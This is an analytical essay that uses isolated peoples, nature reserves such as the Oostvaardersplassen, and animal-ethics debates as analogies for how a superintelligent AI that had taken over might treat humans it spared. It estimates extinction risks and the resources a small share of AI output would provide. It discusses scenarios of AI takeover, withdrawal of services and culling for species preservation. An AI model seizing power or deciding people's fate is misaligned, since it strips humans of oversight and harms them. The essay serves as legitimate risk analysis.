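To test whether isolation was working, Walker and colleagues used satellite images to follow the gardens of eight isolated groups for 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was growing quickly. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed little or no growth, and the researchers classed all seven as critically endangered. They recommended contact for groups that aren't growing, if a government can organise it well.

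This evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. A group that stays the same size isn't necessarily dying out, and one that hides from aircraft may plant less without losing anybody. The researchers accept that people under pressure sometimes give up gardening for hunting. José Carlos Meirelles, who guarded isolated peoples' land for the Brazilian government, said in 2010 that the peoples his team had monitored for 20 years had grown in number. Neither side can make a fair comparison, because the contacted peoples lived in different places and times from those left alone.

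Opponents of planned contact first argued that it was unsafe. Survival International replies in *A Dangerous Controversy* that the contacts Walker and Hill cite as examples were catastrophic. Possuelo's expedition to the Arara is also a warning, since he too had doctors and a plan. Medicine has improved since 1981, but even a 10% death rate would be terrible for people who had not asked anyone to come.

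Feather argued that isolated peoples should decide if, when and how contact happens, and that outsiders should guard the land and have medical help ready. Ten Indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru called the proposal dangerous and illegal in an open letter printed in Survival International's *Uncontacted Peoples*. Some of their members had lived through contact or had parents who did. The anthropologist John Bodley added that contact could simply mean joining the world's poor.

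Feather's other objection seems to me the hardest to answer, and it concerns who would be in charge.

Oil companies, loggers and governments that want the land would gladly use a doctrine of planned contact to gain access to it. A state that can't keep loggers out of a forest is also unlikely to maintain a medical team there for ten years. Walker and colleagues partly concede this, since they advise better protection instead of contact where a government would organise contact badly. In practice the two sides disagree only about groups that are not growing and that a competent, well-funded state could reach. There may be few such groups, because a state like that could usually protect the forest as well.

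### Guessing what the isolated want

Both policies rely on guessing what isolated people want, because nobody can ask them. In November 2026, around 20 isolated Awá approached a government post near Tawari, a Guajajara village in Arariboia. They apparently asked for yams and carried them back into the forest (ABC News, *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety*, 2026). Funai sent health workers, and the ministry warned that a brief visit doesn't mean a group has given up its isolation.

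Survival International's head in Brazil called the request for food a moment of crisis and urged the government to drive out intruders. Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, thinks the destruction of the forest is the likely cause. That is plausible, since loggers have been clearing the area for decades. But the Guajajara patrol had also planted yams for the Awá, who may simply have learned that their neighbours had some, and that would call for a very different response than hunger would.

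Even people who study such signs closely can misread them. An American missionary in Ecuador left presents for the Taromenane, an isolated people, and interpreted the spears they left behind as thanks. Penti Baihua belongs to a closely related people, the Waorani, and remembers life before contact. He said his people never left spears as an invitation. He knew which signs were friendly but refused to describe them, in case the missionary used them.

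Isolated peoples also have to guess which outsiders mean them harm. In 2020, members of an isolated group in Brazil killed Rieli Franciscato with an arrow. He was an official who had spent years protecting them, but they had no way to tell him apart from a rancher.

Some neighbours of isolated peoples offer help without forcing contact. The Huni Kuin people of western Brazil, for example, built a house between two rivers, where they leave tools, pans and bananas for isolated groups to take or ignore.

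### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Disease was the main reason Brazil turned against contact with isolated peoples. A superintelligent AI could probably deliver medicine to a village without infecting anyone, so the strongest practical reason for leaving these peoples alone would not apply to it. The case for its staying away would have to rest on their right to decide for themselves.

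An AI would also have much less need to guess what people want. The Sentinelese can communicate little to a helicopter crew except by shooting arrows, but people could tell an AI what they wanted, and it would understand them. If it gave them no help, it couldn't claim not to know whether they wanted any.

Brazil and Peru also give up timber, gas and gold that their citizens want now, while a patient AI without rivals would probably give up less than a billionth of what it could have. A single AI in full control would have no intruders to police, but if several AIs were competing, the Earth would be more like Arariboia, where loggers intrude.

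Isolated peoples chose their isolation and know how to feed themselves. Most of humanity would not have chosen it, and people in large cities depend on trade that an AI takeover might well have disrupted.

The human record may also make the prospects of people under an AI look better than they are, because isolated peoples have allies among the powerful. Possuelo and his colleagues changed Brazil's policy from inside the government. Judges have ordered states to protect land, and the Guajajara risk their lives to patrol it. These allies are all human and can imagine themselves in the isolated peoples' place. Even with their help, the policy has often failed. After an AI takeover, people could find such allies only among the AIs.

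## What happens to animals that are left alone in nature reserves?

Isolated peoples can show that they want to be left alone, for example by shooting arrows at a helicopter. Wild animals have no comparable way to tell people whether they want to be left alone, and they couldn't stop people from taking any forest or marsh on Earth. In a nature reserve, people have decided to take less than they could. Reserves are therefore another precedent for a superintelligence that spares the weak. They show how well the powerful keep such a promise and what life is like for the animals inside.

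By August 2026, protected areas covered 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters and 9.81% of its seas, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. Other areas managed in ways that conserve nature bring the totals to 18.45% and 10.03%. These shares are far larger than the billionth or so that a superintelligence might give up by sparing the Earth. But protection is often weak, and many reserves allow farming, fishing or logging. The high seas make up over 60% of the ocean's surface, yet the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) says that reserves cover only 1.66% of them. As of 2024, only 1.3% of the ocean lay in reserves whose management had been assessed, according to the trade publication WeAreAquaculture.

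### Does protection hold people back?

A reserve on a glacier will stay empty with or without legal protection, so researchers test the effect of protection by comparing reserves with unprotected land that is similar in other ways, such as remoteness and existing human use. *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas at resisting anthropogenic pressures* (Geldmann, Manica and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 12,315 reserves in 152 countries. It tracked human pressure from 1995 to 2010, using a combined measure of population density, lights at night and cropland. On average, pressure grew no more slowly in the reserves than on the matching land outside.

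In Europe and northern Asia, North America and Australasia, reserves did better than the matching land, but they did worse in tropical Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, and Central and South America. In sub-Saharan Africa, cropland spread almost twice as fast inside reserves as outside them. But forest reserves in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra did slow the growth in pressure.

Geldmann and colleagues suggest that a new reserve can make matters worse by weakening the rights of local communities that used to keep outsiders away, as the Guajajara patrols do in Arariboia. If the government then sends no rangers, nobody guards the land. But planners may have put reserves where they expected trouble, which would make protection look less effective than it was. The index also leaves out hunting, so a reserve that failed to stop ploughing might still have protected its antelopes from poachers.

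In 2022 Hannah Wauchope and colleagues studied about 27,000 populations of waterbirds, comparing their numbers before and after protection, and inside and outside reserves. Protection had mixed effects. Setting land aside and leaving it alone often wasn't enough to help the birds, and reserves that people managed for waterbirds were more likely to benefit them.

### How long does protection last?

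Governments can loosen a reserve's rules, shrink it or abolish it. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019) calls these changes downgrading, downsizing and degazettement. For example, in 1913 the US Congress let San Francisco dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, inside Yosemite National Park, to supply the city with water. PADDDtracker, a database of such decisions, lists more than 4,400 of them in 74 countries between 1892 and 2020. They affected an area nearly the size of India, equal to about a seventh of the land protected today.

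Some of these decisions only allowed a road or a power line, and some returned land to people whom the reserve had shut out. But Geldmann and colleagues link many of the decisions, particularly in the tropics, to mining and other development. Governments tend to put reserves on remote land that few people want, because protecting it means giving up little. Protection granted for that reason is at risk once somebody finds a valuable mineral there, such as copper.

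Even a small yearly risk adds up. If a reserve has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of permanently losing its protection, it has a 90% chance of staying protected for a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. A superintelligence with stable goals might be much more reliable than a long series of governments. But people would depend on its restraint for as long as they lived beside it, so they would need the yearly risk to be extremely low.

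### The Oostvaardersplassen

The Oostvaardersplassen is a fenced reserve of about 56 square kilometres near Amsterdam, on land that Dutch engineers reclaimed from a lake in the late 1960s. The land was too wet to farm and became a marsh full of birds. Managers brought in Heck cattle in 1983, konik horses in 1984 and red deer in 1992 to keep the grass beside the marsh short for geese, according to ICMO2's *Natural processes, animal welfare*, the 2010 report of an international committee on the reserve. WHYY's *The Netherlands’ grand rewilding experiment, gone haywire* puts the founding herds at 32 cattle, 18 horses and 52 deer.

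The biologist Frans Vera believed that wild cattle, horses and deer had kept much of prehistoric Europe open, and he wanted to use these herds to show how. From the mid-1990s the managers mostly left the animals alone. A spokeswoman for the state forestry service told Euronews (2018) that they neither fed the animals nor gave them medical treatment, so that the herds wouldn't outgrow the land. Rangers did free animals stuck in mud, and shot those with broken legs.

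The arrangement had critics from the start. According to *The Oostvaardersplassen Fiasco*, by the historian Bert Theunissen, the government's Council on Animal Affairs objected in 1996 that the animals couldn't leave to look for food. The council argued that people were keeping the animals by fencing them in, and so should feed them. The ministry called the animals wild, but agreed that rangers should shoot dying animals to spare them needless suffering.

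In 2005 a late cold spell killed 34% of the cattle, and photographs of starving animals shocked the public. An international committee concluded that such losses were not exceptional for wild herds, but that these animals had no shelter and could not leave. It advised the government to connect the reserve to other land, and to shoot animals before they starved if they seemed unlikely to survive the winter. The government later decided the connection was too expensive. After another bad winter in 2010, a second committee pointed out that herds also crash in unfenced country. It blamed the fertile soil, which fed far more animals in summer than could live through a hard winter.

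Several mild winters followed, and the herds grew to 5,230 animals. Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers (2018), in *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen*, the reserve's own monitoring report, recorded what happened next:

| Animal | Alive on 1 December 2017 | Dead by 30 April 2018 | Share that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | 3,950 | 2,684 | 68% |
| Konik horses | 1,050 | 467 | 44% |
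| Heck cattle | 230 | 75 | 33% |
| Total | 5,230 | 3,226 | 62% |

Rangers shot 89% of the animals that died, nearly always because they were too thin. The winter was slightly milder than normal overall, and only February was unusually cold. But there were so many animals on so little grass that a few weeks of frost were enough to cause these deaths.

People threw hay over the fences, and the authorities sent riot police to stop activists from feeding the animals. From 1 March the managers handed out 600 tonnes of hay themselves. A committee that the province of Flevoland had appointed before the deaths published its *Advies Beheer Oostvaardersplassen* in April 2018. It accepted that one could see the deaths as a natural correction, but found that the Dutch public would not tolerate them. The committee recommended a limit of about 1,500 animals and an immediate cut to 1,100, which meant shooting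 about 980 more deer, including healthy ones. The province adopted the advice as policy on 11 July 2018 (Provincie Flevoland, 2022).

Hunger is now rare in the Oostvaardersplassen. Ottburg, Lammertsma and colleagues (2025), in *Wetenschappelijke review beleidskader Oostvaardersplassen*, found that since 2018 food shortages had killed fewer than 3% of the cattle and horses and fewer than 1% of the deer. Before 2018, up to 80% of the cattle could be very thin by late winter, compared with at most about 15% since. Managers have fed animals every year since 2019 except 2023, and a vet regularly inspects the herds.

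But the managers still have to remove animals. They aim for 1,100 in spring and 1,500 in autumn, so about 400 must die or leave each year. Provincie Flevoland's *Presentatie De Oostvaardersplassen* (2023) explains that horses go to other reserves, or to slaughter if nobody has room for them. Rangers shoot the surplus cattle because they are unregistered and can't legally be moved alive, and the surplus deer because transport is too stressful for them. If births stay the same, ending hunger in a stable herd changes how animals die but not how many. Contraception could reduce both births and deaths, and the province asked Utrecht University to study it.

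According to Scotland: The Big Picture's *Rewilding Gone Wrong?*, Vera still insists that the experiment should have run its course. *The golden rules of rewilding* judges it a failure by four standards that rewilders themselves use: large core areas, carnivores, corridors between habitats, and compassion. Theunissen puts much of the blame on a popular belief that nature tends towards a balance. People who expected the herds to settle at a comfortable size thought the crashes proved something had gone wrong, and the experts had done little to correct them.

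Governments usually weaken protection for a reserve because somebody wants the land, but the policy of leaving animals alone in the Oostvaardersplassen ended because people couldn't bear to watch them starve. An AI that cared slightly about humans might also find their suffering hard to ignore, and it might intervene in a way they wouldn't welcome, just as the deer wouldn't have welcomed a limit on their numbers.

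### Yellowstone and Isle Royale

Yellowstone National Park in the United States has a similar rule against rescuing wild animals from natural dangers. The philosopher Holmes Rolston describes a bison that fell through river ice there in 1983. Visitors tried to pull it out with a rope, against the park's policy, but they failed and it died. The next year a grizzly bear and her three cubs were stranded on an island when the lake ice melted. Officials rescued them because grizzlies were a threatened species.

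The US National Park Service made a larger exception on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. By 2016 inbreeding had reduced its wolves to two, and the moose they used to hunt were multiplying and stripping the young trees. The service brought in 19 wolves in 2018 and 2019. The wolves bred, and the number of moose fell from about 2,000 to under 1,000 within a few years, which helped the forest at the expense of the moose that the wolves ate.

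### Should people step in?

The philosopher Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that people should let wild animals be. He thought many animals have a right not to be harmed, but that only a moral agent can violate it. On his view, a wolf that kills an elk does it no injustice, so the elk has no claim to our protection from the wolf. Dale Jamieson objected that a boulder can't violate anyone's rights either, yet we ought to warn a hiker who is standing under one. This objection is good because Regan's argument shows that the wolf does nothing wrong but doesn't settle whether we should help the elk.

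Clare Palmer defends restraint on different grounds in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010). She thinks our duties to an animal, beyond not harming it, depend on our history with it. We have no duty to save migrating wildebeest from drowning in a river. But a farmer must feed the horses in the paddock, because people bred them to be dependent and shut them in. On this view, the Council on Animal Affairs was right about the Oostvaardersplassen. The second committee may also have been right that unfenced herds crash, but people who fence animals in must still feed them.

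On Palmer's view, a superintelligence that had left humans alone from the start might owe them no help with floods or disease. If it had instead taken over and left them unable to feed themselves, it would owe them food.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as sovereign communities. In their view, people may not invade or colonise these communities, or let pollution spill into them. People may help as long as they leave a community able to run its own life. They may pull one deer out of a frozen lake or stop a meteor from hitting the forest, but they may not end predation, because they would then have to manage everything the animals did.

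The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta replies that most wild animals don't live well enough for this comparison to work. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life. If the number of frogs stays the same, on average only two of her offspring will live to replace their parents, and the other 1,998 will die young. If nearly all the children in a human country died soon after birth, nobody would cite its sovereignty as a reason not to help. Horta wants people to help wild animals where they can already do so safely, and to study how to do more. Large-scale help is possible. Governments nearly rid western Europe of fox rabies by scattering vaccine baits, though they did so mainly to protect people and pets.

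It is uncertain whether tadpoles can suffer, and Horta's case is weaker if they can't. Helping wild animals also has the same problem as feeding the Dutch herds. A fox saved from rabies may have cubs that starve, so a helper who wants to reduce suffering may have to control births as well as disease. Donaldson and Kymlicka fear this kind of management.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Justice for Animals* (2023), thinks people can no longer simply leave animals alone. Humans already affect every habitat, so they are responsible for much of what happens there. She believes each animal should have the chance to live the life characteristic of its kind, and that people should help where they can. But she is cautious about protecting prey from predators, because people know too little about the consequences.

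A superintelligence would be less able than we are to cite ignorance as a reason not to intervene. The argument from sovereignty applies more strongly to humans than to frogs, since humans can govern themselves, but helping humans who ask for it need not threaten their independence.

### Protecting kinds and protecting individuals

Most reserves exist to protect species and landscapes. Individual animals benefit from having somewhere to live, but the managers' aims may require some of them to die. The Flevoland provincial assembly told its committee that the Oostvaardersplassen was primarily a bird reserve, and that the size of the herds was not a goal in itself. In Yellowstone, officials rescued the bears because of their species, whereas losing one bison did not endanger its species. Regan called sacrificing individuals for the good of an ecosystem "environmental fascism".

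A species can survive the loss of nearly all its members. Ottburg and colleagues cite an estimate that red deer need a population of 400 to stay genetically healthy if they can breed with outside herds, or 4,000 if they can't. If the second figure were roughly right for humans, an AI that wanted only to preserve the human species could keep one person in two million. It might regard everyone else much as the Dutch managers regard surplus deer, and believe it had kept its promise.

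An AI that valued humans as a species might also object when they changed. In the 2000s the British government began killing ruddy ducks, an American species, to stop them from breeding with Spain's rare white-headed ducks. It killed thousands, even though the two species interbred willingly. By similar reasoning, an AI that loved humanity's languages and customs might keep villages apart or forbid young people to move to the city.

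Neither policy would be kindness in Christiano's sense, because neither depends on what the people affected want. An AI that respected what individuals wanted would usually protect their kind too, because many people care about their language, their descendants and the future of humanity. But it would have to accept that some people would let a language die out or choose not to have children.

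## What would people left alone still suffer without rescue?

An AI that left people alone would not add to their troubles, but they would keep the ones they already had. They would still die of illness and old age, and they would still face volcanic eruptions, asteroids, other people's weapons, and any AI that didn't show the same restraint. The first AI would let these deaths happen, although it could probably prevent many of them.

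### Ordinary death

About 61 million people died in 2023, according to WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), a fact sheet from the World Health Organization. The ten leading causes account for 33 million of them. These are the first seven:

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed or blocked arteries to the heart) | 9.5 million |
| Stroke | 6.8 million |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lung damage, often from smoking) | 3.6 million |
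| Pneumonia and other lower respiratory infections | 2.7 million |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million |
| Cancers of the lung and windpipe | 1.8 million |

Old age isn't on the list, because WHO records each death under the disease that caused it. But most of these diseases mainly kill old people, and WHO says ageing populations are the main reason deaths from most leading diseases are rising in rich countries. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will come at age 80 or later, compared with 17% in 1995.

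Many people still die young. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million, including 4.67 million children under five. In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes of death are communicable diseases, such as malaria and tuberculosis.

People left alone could keep improving their own medicine. Worldwide deaths from HIV and AIDS have fallen by 62% since 2000, and deaths from diarrhoeal diseases in low-income countries have roughly halved. But at the present rate, about six billion people would die in each century of waiting for cures. A superintelligence might find most of those cures far sooner, though nobody knows how much it could do about ageing itself.

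Forecasts of how many people an AI would kill usually leave out deaths at the end of a normal lifespan, even if the AI could have prevented them. In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant who made such a forecast excluded cases in which the AI let everyone live a normal lifespan and did nothing to extend it. That is a sensible way to define killing, but it means an AI could kill nobody and still let everyone now alive die.

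### Natural catastrophes

Nobody can directly measure the risk that nature will wipe out humanity, because it has never happened. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked instead from how long people have survived. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is:

e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. The same reasoning applied to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000. These figures are upper limits rather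 than best guesses, and they cover every natural cause, including any that scientists haven't discovered.

One objection is that only a species that has survived can look back on its history. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that the Earth's long history is therefore very weak evidence of how often such planets lose all their life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this effect could distort their results. If the ability to do science arises by chance, the effect raises their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The distortion becomes severe only if that ability was extremely unlikely to appear early.

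*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the problem is essentially irrelevant to estimating such risks. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's eruptions but would have been born whatever happened here. After many generations without a fatal eruption, the Martian should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that someone on Earth with the same evidence should conclude the same, even though that person wouldn't exist if a fatal eruption had happened. This seems right, since what people should believe depends on their evidence, and both have the same geological record.

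Seth Baum makes a more practical criticism, cited in the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). He warns that the 2019 estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Small bands of hunters could survive an eruption by moving and eating other food, but eight billion people depend on regular harvests and trade. The long record of survival is therefore better evidence that some people would live through a disaster than that most would.

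Disasters far short of extinction can also kill huge numbers of people. Estimates of how often a volcano erupts more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once every 1.1 million years to once every 17,000 years. If the higher frequency is right, the chance of such an eruption in the next five centuries is about 3%. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, which today would mean roughly 80 to 400 million people. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to 22.1 million more deaths than normal between 2020 and 2023.

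People can already protect themselves against some of these dangers. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. People living beside a superintelligence would still have this protection only if it let them keep their rockets.

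### What people do to each other

Humanity's long survival is no reassurance about weapons that our ancestors never faced. Murder kills roughly 450,000 people a year, and war usually kills fewer, but a single nuclear war could kill more than either has in all of history.

At the start of 2023 there were about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. One team estimates that this *nuclear winter* could bring the death toll above two billion if the war were between India and Pakistan, and above five billion if it were between Russia and the United States. Another team expects much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, which would make the famine less severe.

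Even if a nuclear war had only a small chance of causing human extinction, that risk would outweigh the natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. At the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction that year would have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for the yearly risk from natural causes.

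Engineered diseases might be even worse. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards *mirror bacteria*, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Predators might be unable to eat them, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop them. Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from engineered diseases. Ord puts it at 1 in 30 over the coming century, while Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it extremely low but don't rule it out.

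### How a small yearly risk adds up

The chance of extinction within t years is one minus the chance of surviving them:

1 − e^(−μt)

The first three rows of this table use the limits for natural risk. The last row is a rough figure for all risks except misaligned AI. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by misaligned AI at one in ten. Removing the AI risk leaves about 7% per century, or roughly 1 in 1,300 per year.

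| Yearly risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 6.9% | 51% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 7.4% | 54% | more than 99.9% |

The last row is the least certain. Ord offers his figures only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, and the philosopher David Thorstad thinks those for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. The risk could also fall if people learned to control their weapons. But if it stayed near 1 in 1,300, people left alone would be more likely than not to destroy themselves within a thousand years.

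For people alive today, ordinary death is still a larger danger than extinction. A 1-in-14,000 yearly chance of losing eight billion people averages about 570,000 deaths a year, less than 1% of the number who die anyway. Even a 1-in-1,300 chance averages about six million a year, or a tenth of that number. Extinction stands out mainly because it would also prevent every later generation from existing.

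### Other AIs

One AI's commitment to leave people alone doesn't bind other AIs. There is no good estimate of how likely a second AI would be to harm people the first had left alone, and the nearest figures concern AI in general. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

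Several AIs could endanger people without fighting each other. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that they could agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another pointed out that colonial powers fought one another constantly and still subdued the peoples they colonised.

Colonial history also shows that one power's restraint can end when another power replaces it. In 1763 Britain forbade its American colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains, on land it reserved for Indigenous peoples. Many settlers ignored the rule even then. After the United States won its independence, Britain could no longer enforce the rule, and settlers crossed the mountains in large numbers.

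A single AI in full control would have its own reasons to suppress rivals, so it would protect people from them even if it didn't care about people. People would be much less safe if the AI shared power, or if it went to another star and left nobody in charge.

### If the AI stops working for people

By the time an AI takes over, people might rely on AI to run power grids, diagnose patients and deliver food to shops. If the AI decides to leave people alone and stops all this work on the same day, many of them might soon die, even though it hasn't attacked anyone or taken their food.

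The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that any catastrophe that cut off power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable. He wasn't writing about AI, but his warning would also apply if an AI stopped running the systems that provide them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. Engineers had most of the machines working again within days because they understood the fault. People might not know how to restart systems that an AI had designed.

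A society that once managed without a service may struggle to do so again. Around 410 Rome stopped governing and defending Britain. Within a few generations the towns were nearly empty and potters had largely stopped using the wheel, which some British potters had used even before the Romans arrived. Historians disagree about how much Rome's departure contributed to this, but the Britons clearly didn't just return to the lives their ancestors had led.

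Non-interference permits the AI to withdraw aid, but leaving would do more than that if people had closed their own control rooms and stopped training engineers because the AI did the job better. They would then be as dependent as the horses in Palmer's paddock. The AI would also be running on computers that people had built. If it took those computers with it, or kept them for its own projects, it would be taking people's property by any ordinary standard.

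A careful AI could avoid most of the harm of withdrawing by giving several years' notice, writing manuals people could follow, and leaving simpler programs to run the grid. But these are all forms of help, which an AI committed strictly to non-interference hasn't promised. If a sudden withdrawal killed one person in a hundred, about 80 million people would die, more than die from all causes in a normal year.

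### Humans who serve ants

Even a devoted AI might fail to rescue people if it helped only in ways they understood. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans keep building bridges while the colonies collapse, because no ant ever wanted them to study disease and they never did. This doesn't trouble them much, since they are still doing their jobs well.

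Conitzer then relaxes the rules. In one version, the humans study the world in their spare time and identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they may still do only their old tasks. In another, they may only give the ants information, but they can't explain infection to them. In a third, they may act on what they know, but only in ways ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies still die.

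All these humans do more for the ants than a non-interfering AI would do for us, since it wouldn't even spear the anteater. The comparison is weaker for diseases we know about, because we understand infection and could ask for a cure, and stronger for dangers we have no concept of. Conitzer admits he can't give a human example of such a danger, since nobody can describe an idea that humans are unable to have. He also accepts that AI might surpass us by less than we surpass ants. In that case it could explain the danger and let us decide what to do.

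In a later memoir, the ants stay on Earth, and the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and never alter it. The humans have covered Mars with laboratories, prevent new diseases, and have started to deal with meteorites and eruptions. An AI could likewise rescue people from many dangers without crossing their boundaries. For example, it could stop an asteroid millions of kilometres away without interfering with anyone on Earth. An AI committed only to non-interference would let the asteroid hit because it had never promised to help, but it could not justify that choice by its respect for boundaries.

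Conitzer still has doubts about this arrangement. The ants might have liked to live on other planets, even if that meant slightly different ant hills, but the rule protecting the hills keeps them where they are.

### The rest of the universe

People left alone on Earth would also lose nearly all the future's resources beyond it if an AI expanded through space and used them for its own purposes. Humanity would still have one planet, and nobody need suffer from the loss.

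Bostrom's widely used definition of an *existential risk* covers anything that threatens either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. An AI that left everyone unharmed but permanently kept people on Earth could cause that loss of potential, which would be a catastrophe under this definition.

How bad this would be depends partly on whether people who might otherwise have lived count. *Longtermists*, who give great moral weight to future generations, think the loss would be immense. Critics reply that concern for hypothetical people can distract from disasters already harming the living, particularly Indigenous and other marginalised peoples. People also disagree about what future would be desirable. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that Bostrom's visions draw heavily on transhumanism, the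 view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and that most people alive today probably wouldn't share them.

In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote that the difference between extinction and survival on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo "doesn't much matter" compared with what becomes of the universe. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. The participant added that telling people they will almost certainly die, if that isn't true, would be like climate activists claiming that a missed target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that he does expect people to die, and guessed that most people who say they care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones would change their minds on reflection.

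Soares may be right about what people would think after long reflection, but that is hard to test. Someone who doesn't care about galaxies can still care a lot about the future on Earth. The planet may stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If ten billion people lived on it at a time, each for a hundred years, there would be 10¹⁷ more lives, about a million times as many as there have been so far. But if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 870,000, humanity would last 870,000 years on average, less than a thousandth of the time available. At 1 in 1,300, it would last an average of 1,300 years. So if an AI never rescued anyone, humanity could lose nearly all of its future on Earth.

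### Humanity has never had a rescuer

People have lived without a superintelligence to save them for at least 200,000 years. They fell ill and buried their dead, but most of them presumably thought their lives worth living. Nobody thinks a life in 1950 was worthless for lack of an AI to cure cancer. If an AI left people alone today, they would also have vaccines, anaesthetics and weather forecasts, which nearly all their ancestors lacked.

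This is a good answer to anyone who says that life without rescue would be hardly better than death. It is a weaker reason to expect humanity to last. Other human species had no rescuer either, and they all died out even though none of them had nuclear weapons. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years, while the typical species in the human family lasted somewhere between 600,000 and a million.

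People have always rescued each other. Sailors launch lifeboats, and doctors cross borders to fight epidemics. An AI that otherwise left people alone but banned the technology they needed for these rescues would make them worse off than before.

A father in 1300 whose daughter was dying of an infected wound couldn't have got antibiotics from anyone. After an AI takeover, a father in the same position might know that a nearby machine could cure his daughter and had decided not to. That knowledge would give him a grief the medieval father didn't have, whether or not the machine owed him the cure.

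Before the takeover, people could hope to find cures themselves, perhaps with the help of AI that worked for them. In 1950, cancer patients could at least expect medicine to improve for their grandchildren. An AI that took over and then left everyone alone might preserve people's lives much as they were, but still take away many of the improvements they had reason to expect.

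## Would being given resources be better than being left alone?

An AI that practised only non-interference would let people die of diseases it could cure. An AI that also gave people resources could prevent many of those deaths, and this might take little more of its resources than leaving people alone. In the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Soares, people disagreed about how much good a very small share of an AI's resources would do.

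### What would a trillionth buy?

One participant argued that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on what people want would in effect give them a small utopia, with longer and better lives than they would have had without AI. The participant worried that readers who heard that a takeover had a 50% chance of killing everyone might picture this utopia as the other 50%, and so fear misaligned AI too little. Another participant answered, and Christiano agreed, that the utopia doesn't follow, because the AI might have other, stronger preferences about humans. Such an AI could spend a trillionth of its resources on people's wishes and still keep them in conditions they hated.

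It is easier to say what the share could pay for. The standard figure for the Sun's output, which the IAU (2015), the international union of astronomers, adopted, is 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. The news agency IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.3 billion. A trillionth of the Sun's output, divided equally, would therefore give each person:

(3.828 × 10²⁶ × 10⁻¹²) / (8.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 46,000 watts

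The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That averages about 19 trillion watts, or 2,300 watts per person. The sunlight figure in the middle row below comes from the Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*.

| Share of the Sun's output | Total, in trillions of watts | Per person | Multiple of present energy supply |
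|---|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | 383 | 46 kilowatts | 20 |
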